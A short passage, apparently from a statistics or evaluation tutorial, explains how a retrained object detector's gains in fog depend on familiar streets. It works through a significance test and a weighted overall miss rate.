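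The first row shows 60% fewer missed objects, but the second shows that nearly half of this gain depended on familiar streets, and the next two show almost no benefit in any other fog. Reporting only the first row would therefore overstate the improvement.

The increase in missed objects on unchanged scans may be due to chance. If the retrained detector lost 20 objects and gained 8, the earlier formula for losses and gains gives z = 12/√28 ≈ 2.3. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance if the objects are independent. If fog makes up 1% of driving, the overall share of missed objects rises from 0.99 × 6% + 0.01 × 22% = 6.2% to 0.99 × 7.2% + 0.01 × 22.3% = 7.4%.
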